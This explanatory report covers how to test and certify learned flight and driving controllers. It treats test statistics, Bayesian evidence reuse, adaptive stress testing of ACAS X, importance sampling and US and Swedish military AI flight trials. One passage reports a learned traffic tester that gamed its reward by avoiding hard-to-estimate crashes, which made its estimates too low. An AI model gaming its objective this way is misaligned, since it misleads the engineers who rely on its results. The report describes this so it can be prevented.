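In the example, each manufacturer could show that its filter met its specification, because the fault lay in how the two filters worked together. The main legal and moral responsibility seems to belong to whoever approved both types for the same airspace without a common rule or a joint test. A manufacturer shares that responsibility if it failed to disclose what its filter assumed about other aircraft. No agreement is possible with unfamiliar or hostile aircraft, so a filter has to assume that they will do nothing to avoid a collision.

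### Longer missions

If each step has a probability p of a violation and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one violation in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each step independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 steps is about 63 per cent. A system that makes 100 decisions a second takes that many steps in 100 seconds of flight. In an hour it takes 360,000, so keeping the risk for the hour below 1 per cent requires a failure chance per step below about 1 in 36 million.

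Real violations tend to come in groups, since a gust that causes one unsafe step usually causes several. If they always come in runs of 100 steps, an average of 1 unsafe step in 10,000 means one run per million steps, and the risk of any violation over 10,000 steps is only about 1 per cent. An assessor therefore cannot determine a mission's risk from the violation rate per step alone. Without assuming independence, that rate gives only an upper limit, which is the number of steps times the rate (n × p). The more useful figure is the share of complete missions with any violation, measured in tests as long as the real mission.

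Rare failures also provide little training signal. If one flight in 10,000 fails and each update uses 1,000 flights, about 90 per cent of updates will contain no failure, and the policy will appear perfectly safe. In the rest, the failure rate will look at least ten times higher than it is. A Lagrange multiplier driven by these estimates would mostly drift downwards and occasionally jump. Measuring how close each flight came to a violation helps, because every flight then provides information. The function B of Zhang, So and colleagues does this.

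Errors in a vehicle's estimate of its position also build up over long flights. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) notes that without satellite navigation, an aircraft may rely on motion sensors whose position estimate drifts by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. After three hours, the error could be 2.4 nautical miles, or about 4.4 kilometres. A geofence's margin would have to grow at the same rate, eventually leaving no usable area.

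Search, a test pilot, also points out that the learned agents on the X-62A received the other aircraft's position and motion directly, as fewer than 100 numbers. An aircraft in service would have to work these out from far more sensor data, with false alarms and gaps. A policy can use its memory of earlier readings to bridge a gap, but the longer the gap, the more places the other aircraft could be. If that aircraft closes at up to 300 metres per second, ten seconds without contact adds 3 kilometres of uncertainty. The filter must either allow for all of this uncertainty or allow for less, with an estimate of the added risk.

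### Do more simulation and larger networks solve the problem?

More simulation helps in some cases. Kenton and colleagues' agents still entered the lava after training on 1,000 grids, but earlier work had achieved perfect results with 10,000. *GCBF+* needed only three hours of training on 8 vehicles to handle hundreds more in uncrowded space. More simulation is a good remedy when failures come from situations that the simulator can produce but training has not yet covered.

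The 2025 results of Zhang, So and colleagues show a limit to this remedy. They trained every method until its results stopped improving, but the penalty methods still led to either unsafe behaviour or poor task performance, depending on the penalty's weight. Longer training of the same kind would therefore probably not have helped, whereas a different training objective did. Changing the reward also raised the success rate of the drone in the wood from 35 to 94 per cent with the same training scenes.

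Simulation also becomes inefficient as failures become rarer. A thousand simulated drones flying in real time would need about 114 years to reach the billion flight hours in which one "extremely improbable" failure is expected. At a thousand times real speed, they would still need six weeks. Simulation cannot reveal a failure that depends on something the simulator leaves out, however long it runs.

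Ladner and colleagues compare standard and wider, and therefore larger, versions of the same network designs, though in image recognition, not control. "Proved" is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier could prove, within 1,000 seconds per image, that no small change to the pixels alters the answer.

| Images and largest change per pixel | Network | Correct | Proved | Ran out of time |
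|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wider | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wider | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

The wider network was more accurate every time, but the proved share fell in two of the three pairs. In the first pair, the wider network may still be more robust. If every unfinished proof had succeeded, its share would be 74.6 per cent, against 72.6 for the standard network, but the time allowed was too short to determine which is better. A larger controller could similarly be safer but harder to approve.

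Violations do not reliably fall as reward rises. In Wagner and colleagues' 2025 comparison, the safest training methods often earned the least reward. In *GCBF+*, as the area became more crowded, a learned method that relied on collision penalties still brought nearly every vehicle to its goal, but its safety rate dropped sharply, which measuring arrivals alone would have missed. The graph-based method stayed safer, but more of its vehicles blocked one another and never arrived.

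None of these control experiments varied network size while keeping everything else fixed. Anyone who proposes a larger network or more training as a safety measure should therefore show that it works for the controller in question. They should plot the reward and the share of missions with a violation separately against network size and amount of training, using several random seeds and conditions that training did not include. If the reward curve keeps improving after the violation curve has levelled off, further increases in network size or training will make the aircraft more capable but no safer.

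## Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

A controller that completes every test mission without a violation may still fail too often for service, because tests can miss a rare failure by chance. The number of tests limits how low a failure rate the results can support. If the required rate is below that limit, engineers can search for failures in a simulator, or test in harsher conditions and correct the results for the difference in conditions.

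### What clean results can show

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The 14 per cent limit for 20 drone flights without a collision comes from this formula (the approximation gives 15), and 3,000 successes would lower the limit to 0.1 per cent. The rule also works for flight hours. Showing that a system fails less than once per million hours takes about 3 million hours without a failure, or almost three and a half years for 100 aircraft flying day and night.

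The 95 per cent figure means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. It does not mean that the system is 95 per cent likely to be safe, since that probability also depends on what the assessor knew beforehand.

Kalra and Paddock's RAND study *Driving to Safety* applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, so self-driving cars would have to go 275 million miles without a fatality to show that they are at least as safe. The study concluded that test driving alone could not provide this evidence, because the fleets of the time would have needed tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive that far.

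A single failure raises the requirement from 3 million hours to about 4.7 million, even if everyone agrees that it was bad luck. Similar tests also raise it, because a hundred flights over the same course on one calm afternoon test little more than one set of weather conditions. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) studied software tests whose results may depend on one another. They found that each additional failure requires significantly more testing, and that an assessor who starts with too little confidence can eventually lose confidence as good results accumulate. This can happen because an unbroken run of successes is also what one would expect if the tests were near-copies of each other.

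Test records also have to distinguish between kinds of failure, because missing a danger has very different consequences from intervening needlessly. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that a log without this detail can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. In their illustrative log, a car's safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two missed dangers and two needless interventions. An assessor who knows only that there were four failures can't tell how many were missed dangers.

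Interventions are also hard to score. If a filter brakes and no crash follows, engineers can't tell from the log whether the vehicle would have crashed otherwise. They have to reconstruct the situation in a simulator with the filter off, so the answer depends on the simulator.

### Why a software change weakens earlier evidence

The 3/n rule applies only to a system that stays the same. Retraining produces a new policy, so strictly speaking, the count of failure-free hours restarts at zero. This would make it impossible to show a low failure rate for software that changes every month, so researchers have looked for ways to use earlier tests as partial evidence about the new policy.

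*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states a few limited beliefs, and the method calculates the lowest confidence in the system's safety that is consistent with those beliefs and the test results. Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent confident before any road tests that a self-driving car is 100 times safer than human drivers. Then 69 million miles without a fatality are enough for 95 per cent confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor starts with only 10 per cent confidence, it takes 476 million miles.

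The saving comes entirely from the prior belief, so that belief needs good evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that verifying a simple backup system could provide some of it. For an aircraft, a proof about the safety filter could provide similar evidence.

If the manufacturer updates the software after those 69 million miles, the number of further miles needed without a fatality depends on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old one.

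| Confidence that the update is no worse | Further fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80 per cent, the new version needs more testing than the old one did, because the assessor's strong prior belief was about the old version and only a weaker belief about how the two compare carries over. Extra miles with the old version reduce the testing required up to a point, then increase it, because a nearly perfect record is also consistent with the old version having been exceptionally good and the new one being worse.

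A change in operating conditions raises the same problem. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that moves from winter to summer driving with the same software. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous, and wants to show that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 traffic situations. Here, 1,000 failure-free winter tests provide about as much evidence as 120 failure-free summer tests, and each further winter test adds less. The assumption that the new conditions are no worse needs checking in each case. For the drone in the wood, summer brings less wind but also leaves that hide branches.

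Engineers sometimes argue from a trend instead, since each corrected fault should make the software more reliable. The trend shows that the work is going well, but it cannot replace the missing tests. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA analysis by Butler and Finelli, tests the argument on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 corrections before its failure probability on a ten-hour flight fell to one in a billion. Finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program at ten inputs a second.

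### Training a tester to find failures

Random simulation spends nearly all its runs on uneventful flights when failures are rare. Failure search instead uses an algorithm to look for the conditions that cause them. In adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, developed with aircraft as the main case, this algorithm is itself a reinforcement learner. The controller under test stays fixed while the tester learns:

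1. The simulator starts from a chosen situation, such as two aircraft on converging paths.
2. The tester chooses a disturbance for the next time step, such as a gust, a sensor error or a turn by the other aircraft.
3. The controller responds as it would in service, and the simulator moves forward one step.
4. The tester receives a reward, and the process repeats until the system fails or time runs out.
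5. After many runs, the tester favours the sequences of disturbances that earned the most.

The reward has two parts:

at each step: log p(x)

at the end: R if the system failed, or −d if it did not

Here p(x) is the probability of the disturbance x in normal operation, R is a bonus, and d is the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to a failure. The miss distance lets the tester learn from runs that don't fail. The gap between R and −d has to be large enough that a failure is always worth more than a likely but harmless run.

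Adding the logarithms of the probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the best score goes to the most probable sequence that ends in failure. Suppose that in each second the air is calm with probability 0.9, gusty with probability 0.09 and violent with probability 0.01. If one violent second and two calm ones can push the drone into a trunk, that sequence has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.0081. If three gusty seconds in a row can do the same, their probability is about 0.0007. The first sequence scores −4.8 and the second −7.2, so the tester reports the violent gust. Without the logarithm term, the tester could just as readily report an absurd failure, such as an oncoming driver swerving into a car at the last moment, which would make almost any car crash.

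### What the search found in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In 2018, the standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS, the system then in use. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the prototypes as compiled programs, so the team could not see their internal state. The method did not need that state, because the tester controlled only the random numbers that drove the simulation. Reusing the same numbers reproduced the same flight, so the tester could return to any promising moment and try a different continuation.

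In the simulator, pilots obeyed the system's first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. The tester controlled how they flew when they had no instruction. A model based on national radar data gave the probability of each manoeuvre in the two-aircraft tests. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

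The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. These are not failure rates, because the encounters started from dangerous positions and the tester then looked for the worst continuation. In large random simulations of one kind of encounter, ACAS X had a near-collision rate of about 1 in 5,700. Random sampling would have been a poor way to find the causes, because given the same computing time as the search, it found no near collisions in the same kind of encounter.

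Several of the two-aircraft failures depended on timing. One aircraft was told to climb while it was above the other, but the two swapped heights during the pilot's five-second delay, so it began its climb from below. A later instruction to reverse took effect too late. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received conflicting messages and the same instruction about how fast to climb, so they converged without gaining vertical separation. The messages coordinated the aircraft in pairs, a weakness that specialists in multi-vehicle safety call a leaky corner. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

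A variant of the method compares two systems by running two simulators side by side with the same random numbers. The tester earns its bonus if one system fails and the other does not. Across 2,700 starting positions, the search found 28 near collisions, from 10 of the positions, that occurred with ACAS X but not with TCAS. With the roles reversed, it found 39, from 22 positions. This agrees with the random simulations, in which ACAS X was also safer overall, and the 28 cases show the developers where the newer system is worse. Comparing an old and a new version of a policy in the same way would directly test the belief that an update is no worse.

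### From failures to a failure rate

A failure search produces examples, but it does not show how often the system fails. Importance sampling does, by making dangerous conditions more common in the tests and then giving each result a weight:

weight = probability of the conditions in service / probability of the conditions in the tests

estimated failure rate = sum of the weights of the failed runs / number of runs

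Suppose harsher conditions cause 100 failures in 1,000 runs, and the conditions in every failed run are 100,000 times more common in the tests than in service. Each failure then has a weight of 10⁻⁵, so the estimated rate is 100 × 10⁻⁵ / 1,000, or one in a million. Repeating the 1,000 runs would typically give between 90 and 110 failures, so the error is about 10 per cent. Testing under service conditions would also need about 100 failures for that precision, and at a rate of one in a million that would take roughly 100 million runs.

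This case is idealised because all the failures have the same weight. In practice, weights vary, and badly chosen test conditions can give a falsely low estimate that looks precise. Suppose strong wind occurs on 1 flight in 1,000 and makes the drone crash 20 per cent of the time. The testers expect wind to be the main danger, so they include it in 990 of 1,000 simulated flights. About 198 of these crash, each with a weight of about 0.001, and the estimated crash rate is 2 in 10,000. With so many crashes, the apparent error is only about 6 per cent.

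But suppose the drone also crashes on 1 calm flight in 200, because it flies faster in still air and sometimes clips a branch. The true rate is then 52 in 10,000, which is 26 times the estimate. About 95 per cent of such test programmes would have no crash in their ten calm flights and would produce the lower figure. In the rest, a single calm crash would have a weight of about 100 and push the estimate above 10 per cent. The method is correct on average, but nearly every result is too low. A thousand ordinary flights would probably have revealed the problem, because about five of them would be expected to crash.

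Testers can reduce this risk by running a fixed share of the tests in ordinary conditions. If the share is a tenth, no weight can exceed 10. They should also report the largest weights, because an estimate that depends on one or two runs is unreliable. More runs will not correct the estimate if the tests leave out a dangerous condition.

Good test conditions are harder to choose for long tests because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of all its steps. If the testers double the probability of a gust at each of 100 steps, a run with a gust at every step has a weight of 1/2¹⁰⁰. Small changes at many steps therefore produce enormous differences between the weights of runs, and a few runs can largely determine the result.

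### Teaching traffic to test a car

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) combines importance sampling with a learned tester that controls the traffic around the self-driving car under test. Most of the time, the other cars drive as people do, according to models built from recorded driving. At selected moments, the car best placed to cause a crash makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, with a probability that a neural network sets. Because only a few moves depart from normal driving, the importance weights stay manageable.

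Crashes were so rare in normal traffic that the network could not learn from ordinary training data. On a simulated two-lane road, the car crashed about 1.6 times per 10 million drives of 400 metres. The team used dense reinforcement learning, which discards every step at which no nearby car could affect the risk of a crash within about a second. It then joins the remaining steps as if they were consecutive, so that training links a crash to the decisions that mattered. In a preliminary task, where the network only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3 per cent of the steps. Training on the rest succeeded, while the same algorithm made no progress when trained on all the data.

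For the estimation task, the network receives a reward of zero unless the car crashes, in which case it receives a penalty that grows with the weight of the crash. It therefore learns to produce traffic in which the car's likely crashes happen often and have small weights. However, if the network also controls which drives it trains on, it can avoid penalties by never producing the crashes that are hard to estimate. Feng and colleagues observed this in an experiment, and the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate. They prevented it by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed rule that chose a dangerous manoeuvre 1 per cent of the time.

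The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30 per cent.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane road, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane road, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
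| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The simulated results are strong evidence for the method. The team also simulated about 234 million drives in ordinary traffic on the two-lane road, and the weighted results from the trained traffic matched the results of those drives on total crash rate, crash types and severity. The trained traffic caused about 20,000 times as many crashes, so the results could match only if the weights corrected for that difference.

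For the last two rows, a real Lincoln car drove round test tracks in Michigan while a computer added virtual traffic, so the car could crash repeatedly without damage. The team simplified the traffic models for these tests because even the accelerated method would otherwise have needed about 10,000 laps. The car also received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio, so the tests did not examine whether its cameras and other sensors would have detected them. The reduction of more than 100,000 times therefore applies to the car's decisions in simplified traffic. None of the figures include the computing needed to train the tester, which ran on 500 processor cores.

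A test designed around one vehicle may not suit another well. Feng and colleagues tried the same trained traffic on a second simulated car and still needed about 1,000 times fewer tests, but the two cars may have had similar weaknesses. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) instead uses dense reinforcement learning to adapt the traffic to the vehicle under test. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle test centre, Shuo Feng expects the approach to also help validate aerospace systems, though the 2023 experiments covered only cars.

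### Recent work on robots and black-box policies

An outside assessor may have no access to a policy's network or training data. *ROVER* (Sakano, An et al., 2025) proposes that a regulator write rules in temporal logic and score recorded runs against them. Each score is the margin by which a run satisfies or breaks a rule. If a drone must stay above 100 metres, a run with a lowest height of 104 metres scores 4, and one with a lowest height of 97 metres scores −3. For each rule, the regulator then looks at the total score over all runs, the worst score, and the average score of the runs that broke the rule. A worst score far below that average suggests a rare but severe failure that deserves a closer search.

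The team used these scores to guide the retraining of two policies, one for the racing game *Mario Kart* and one for a small wheeled robot. Across six rules, the share of runs that complied rose by an average of 43.8 per cent, and on the real robot, compliance with a rule for smooth driving improved by 27 per cent. But the worst violations became less severe for only three of the six rules. Like an average cost, a total can hide bad runs, so an assessor should focus mainly on the worst run and the share of violations. The method scores only the runs it receives and does not search for rare failures.

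Other researchers try to turn sampled runs into a formal guarantee, such as 99 per cent confidence that at most 1 run in 1,000 breaks a rule. For a fixed policy and a fixed rule, this takes about 4,600 runs without a violation, by the same calculation as the 3/n rule. Raising the confidence level to 99.9999 per cent takes only about three times as many runs, but lowering the maximum failure rate to 1 in a million takes 1,000 times as many.

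*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) uses sampled runs to estimate which states are safe. It draws two boundaries, one strict and one lenient, and treats the states between them as uncertain. A generative network then creates new starting states in this region, and the policy trains on them. In standard simulated tasks, this narrowed the gap between the boundaries much more effectively than random disturbances did. The method's safety guarantee assumes that the sampled runs are representative of those in service. For an aircraft, this assumption is often the hardest part to justify, because any distribution shift breaks it, though Prashant and Easwaran call it "trivial".

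There is less evidence for drones. RL-STPA's wind and sensor tests follow a list that engineers write in advance. The list covers known hazards well but can miss unusual combinations. A learned tester could start from the same list and search for the most likely combination that breaks the separation limit.

### Where failure search falls short

A tester exploits errors in a simulator just as a policy does. If the simulated drone sways unrealistically in gusts, the search may report crashes that cannot happen in flight. Some of the ACAS X failures had a milder form of this problem. In some, pilots suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft, but real pilots would have received an earlier warning that the simulator left out. In others, it was unclear how the aircraft could have reached their starting positions. Engineers should therefore replay each important failure in a more detailed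 simulator or with real equipment before they redesign anything. If the simulator is less demanding than reality, the search can miss real failures, and this error is harder to notice because there is no reported failure to check.

The tester may also keep returning to one failure. The reward in adaptive stress testing treats all failures alike, so after finding one, the tester keeps looking for more likely ways to produce it. Starting the search from many different situations and grouping the results by cause both help. Developers can also correct the first failure and search again, though each correction creates a new version to test. The number of failures found is a poor measure of a search, because 50 reports may describe the same fault.

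A search that finds no failures does not prove that none exist. In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the tester had missed it. Network verification can prove that a failure is absent, but so far only for limited properties and fairly simple models of the vehicle. An unsuccessful search is therefore stronger evidence that no failures exist if the same search finds deliberately planted faults.

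Both the search and the estimated failure rate depend on a model of how likely different conditions are. If strong gusts are ten times as common as in the model, a failure that needs three independent gusts is 1,000 times as common, and the search might have ranked it too low to report. Engineers can repeat the calculation with different assumptions about gusts. If the estimate changes from one in a million to one in a thousand, measuring how often strong gusts occur is probably the most useful next step.

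### What this offers military testers

Military testers have fewer flights than car makers have road miles, and a new aircraft has no crash statistics. Thirty flights without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that reliability figures for software are valuable for showing that a system's risks are as low as reasonably practicable. He demonstrates that such figures are possible in at least one meaningful case, but thinks they are unlikely to be practical in every case.

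When testers search for failures in simulation, they can use their scarce flights to check the simulator. Suppose the search finds that a drone passes dangerously close to a tree when a gust arrives during a turn. The testers can fly that turn at a safe height with a virtual tree, much as the Lincoln drove among virtual cars. If the simulator predicts a gap of 4 metres and the drone repeatedly leaves only 1.5 metres, the simulator is too optimistic and every failure rate calculated from it is suspect. A few flights can reveal such an error, whereas testers would learn very little about rare crashes from the same number of routine flights. Good agreement in a few cases is weaker evidence about the simulator, because it may still be wrong in other situations.

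The lack of statistics on opponents' behaviour is a harder problem. Feng and colleagues could model traffic from recorded driving and check their estimates against hundreds of millions of ordinary simulated drives. Military testers can measure wind, sensor noise and component wear, so an estimated failure rate for those conditions can be reasonable. But they have no comparable record of how opponents jam signals or manoeuvre, so a failure rate that averages over hostile actions is mostly a guess.

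It is better to report results for natural and hostile conditions separately. For natural conditions, testers can report a failure rate and the assumptions behind it, for example one crash in 100,000 flights if strong gusts occur on at most 1 flight in 50. For hostile conditions, they can drop the likelihood term from the testing agent's reward, limit the opponent to what is physically possible, and report the worst outcome the search found.

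Testers can also store the exact conditions of each failure and replay them against every new software version, which takes minutes in a simulator. Passing these replays shows only that the new version avoids old failures, so testers should then run a new search for cases in which it fails and its predecessor does not.

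## Moving from simulation to flight in military programmes

Flight tests check the simulator as well as the controller, because each can be wrong in ways that simulation cannot reveal. The United States took fighter-flying software from a simulated contest to a practice fight against a crewed jet in about three years. It has since moved on to live sensors, ordinary F-16s and uncrewed aircraft. Military programmes call this kind of software an "agent", which may be a policy trained by reinforcement learning but may also use other kinds of AI or conventional code.

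### From a simulated contest to a crewed opponent

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) in 2019. It used dogfighting, or close-range air combat, as a test problem for software that pilots could trust. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) recounts the AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, in which agents flew simulated F-16s against each other. The winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. Nobody had trained it to follow pilots' safety rules for practice fights, and a simulated collision does no real damage. The trials were therefore evidence of the agent's skill, but not that it could fly safely around other aircraft.

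In December 2022, four developers flew their agents on the X-62A, the modified two-seat F-16 that later carried the Guardrails filter. DARPA had planned to use smaller aircraft first but skipped that stage, which saved a year or more. A safety pilot sat in the X-62A, ready to take control, and the agents faced only simulated opponents. An agent flew the aircraft for more than 17 hours, according to Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023). ACE's manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA does not describe these differences, which would help an outside assessor decide which of the simulator's other predictions to doubt.

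The agent next flew the X-62A against a real F-16 with a pilot in it. Kohler (2024), writing for the Air Force in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in less than a year. The X-62A flew defensive manoeuvres first, so the team could watch the agent near another aircraft before the two flew towards each other. In the later nose-to-nose engagements, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined speed, they were just over a second from meeting. A safety pilot therefore has to judge whether the paths will cross several seconds before an emergency becomes obvious.

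Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to switch the agent off during the dogfights, but doesn't claim this for all 21 flights. Even 21 flights without a takeover would be compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with takeovers on up to about 13 per cent of flights. An average of nearly 5,000 lines of code changed per flight, so the later flights tested rather different software from the earlier ones. The campaign is good evidence that a team can fly a learned agent near a crewed jet without an accident if a pilot supervises it closely, but it can't give a failure rate for any one agent.

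Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the aircraft in May 2024 while its agent pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour. The ride showed the service's confidence, but it added only one flight to the statistical evidence.

### How a test team contains a bad command

A safety pilot is the last of several layers of protection. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes the others in a hazard analysis of a hypothetical flight test named Have Leash. In the test, a neural network trained with proximal policy optimisation would fly a wingman aircraft, either the X-62A or a Learjet with similar test equipment, into formation with a crewed leader.

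Each command from the network would pass through three layers:

1. A filter based on control barrier functions corrects commands that would bring the wingman too close to the leader or take it across a geofence.
2. An envelope monitor watches quantities such as airspeed, load factor and angle of attack. If one leaves its permitted range, the monitor disconnects the experiment and gives control to the safety pilot.
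3. The safety pilot watches everything else and can take control at any time.

The filter's limit must be tighter than the monitor's, and the monitor's tighter than the airframe's. As an illustration, if the airframe tolerates 9 g, the monitor might trip at 6 g and the filter might keep its commands below 5 g. The gap between 6 and 9 g leaves the pilot room to recover the aircraft. If the filter could command 7 g to prevent a collision, the monitor would end the test during the manoeuvre. If the filter's limit is too close to the monitor's, the monitor will often trip needlessly. Hobbs and colleagues leave the size of that gap to the designers.

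The test plan also introduces the danger gradually. At first the "leader" is a computer simulation that sends position reports to the real wingman. A person in a ground simulator can then take over the role, followed by a real aircraft. An early mistake would therefore cause a collision only with a virtual aircraft. The team would run every scenario in simulation before flying it, and would also test the filter with scripted commands to keep the network's behaviour from affecting the result. The flights would test networks trained with and without the filter, which earlier experiments had compared only in simulation.

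Have Raider, an older project on the same aircraft (its hazard analysis dates from 2015), introduced automatic collision avoidance cautiously. A conventional controller flew a similar formation task while the collision avoidance system ran throughout, only recording when it would have acted. The safety pilot remained responsible for separation. Such a trial lets engineers count needless interventions before the system has any authority over the aircraft.

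The hazard analysis itself asks how each signal between aircraft, crew and software could do harm. A signal can be wrong for the situation, missing, mistimed, or too long or short. Some of the resulting requirements are easy to overlook:

| Fault or change | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The leader reports a wrong position | Both aircraft check that the value is plausible, and the leader marks a bad one as invalid |
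| Position reports stop | The wingman follows a contingency plan once it can no longer estimate the position well enough |
| The filter fails | It alerts the pilot and sends an error signal that automatically transfers control |
| The crew redraws the geofence in flight | The safety pilot flies during the change, and software first checks that the aircraft can still avoid crossing the new fence |
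| The filter's own recovery is too violent | Its commands stay within the limits of the structure and the pilot's body |

Some rules exist mainly to keep the safety pilot effective. For example, a wingman within 500 feet of the leader should fly level with it or lower, because the safety pilot may otherwise lose sight of the leader. The network learns this rule in training but the filter does not enforce it, so Hobbs and colleagues require that the pilot be told about any such rules. A pilot who trusts the agent too much may also react late. DARPA had test pilots fly L-29 jets with sensors that recorded their physiological responses, to find out whether they trusted the agent while working on other tasks.

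Have Leash would have flown by day, in clear weather, with no other traffic nearby and no opponent. The analysis lists loss of satellite navigation, loss of communications and hostile takeover of the aircraft among the possible causes of an accident, but it leaves most of the contingency plans for later. The analysis is a good model for making a test safe, but an operational aircraft would need a much larger one, because its operators can't choose the weather or which other aircraft are nearby.

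### Live sensors and ordinary F-16s

Throughout 2025, Lockheed Martin and students at the Air Force Test Pilot School worked on Have Remy, a project on how to train and evaluate agents that manoeuvre to evade missiles. According to Aerospace America, the project aimed to show that agents trained in simplified, randomised simulations could transfer their skills to the X-62A. This approach applies domain randomisation to a full-size jet. The Aviationist (2026) reports that engineers corrected the code and loaded it onto the aircraft within hours. Quick corrections make testing more productive, but an assessor needs a record of which version flew each test and which tests the team repeated after each change.

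Most earlier X-62A tests gave the agent simulated sensor data. In April 2026, in a project called HAVE HEAT, an agent used a live infrared sensor to find and intercept a real T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights, after three months of integration and ground tests. The test pilot Search had pointed out that agents on the X-62A received the other aircraft's position directly, and HAVE HEAT begins to address that limitation.

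The announcement reports 27 completed intercepts but not the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown. It also omits how often the sensor lost the target, how close the aircraft came to each other and whether the safety pilot took over. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) gives the same totals and no information about failures. The flights show that an agent can fly on real sensor data, but not how it behaves when those data are poor.

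A parallel project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, was closer to safety research. The team installed an agent from another developer and tested improved rules for keeping an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its user. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes the test but does not report how often the rules intervened or whether the aircraft crossed any limit. Those results would have been especially useful to anyone designing a safety filter.

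The X-62A is the only aircraft of its kind, which limits how much testing it can do. The VENOM programme therefore converts standard F-16s for AI control. DARPA (2026) announced in July that one of them was flying under an agent's control at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The added equipment connects to the flight controls and sensors without altering the jet's core software, and a pilot in the cockpit can switch between human and AI control. With several converted jets, researchers can fly more hours and can also test whether an agent developed on one airframe works equally well on another, which they cannot do with the X-62A alone.

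The VENOM jets will serve DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which aims to fly several agents together in combat beyond visual range and to let human pilots command teams of uncrewed aircraft. Engineers will have to extend the safety protections as well as the agents to handle several aircraft. If two agents turn towards each other and both safety pilots take over at once, the pilots may choose the same escape unless the plan says who climbs and who descends. Have Leash avoided this problem by making the wingman mainly responsible for separation, but that rule is harder to apply with four aircraft. James Valpiani, who managed AIR until July, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it.

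### Agents on Sweden's Gripen

Sweden has flown AI agents on the Gripen E, a fighter that Saab builds for operational service. One of them, Centaur, made by the European company Helsing, flew over the Baltic on 28 May and 3 June 2025. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* reports that the agent flew against a Gripen with a human pilot, with a safety pilot aboard the agent's aircraft ready to take control.

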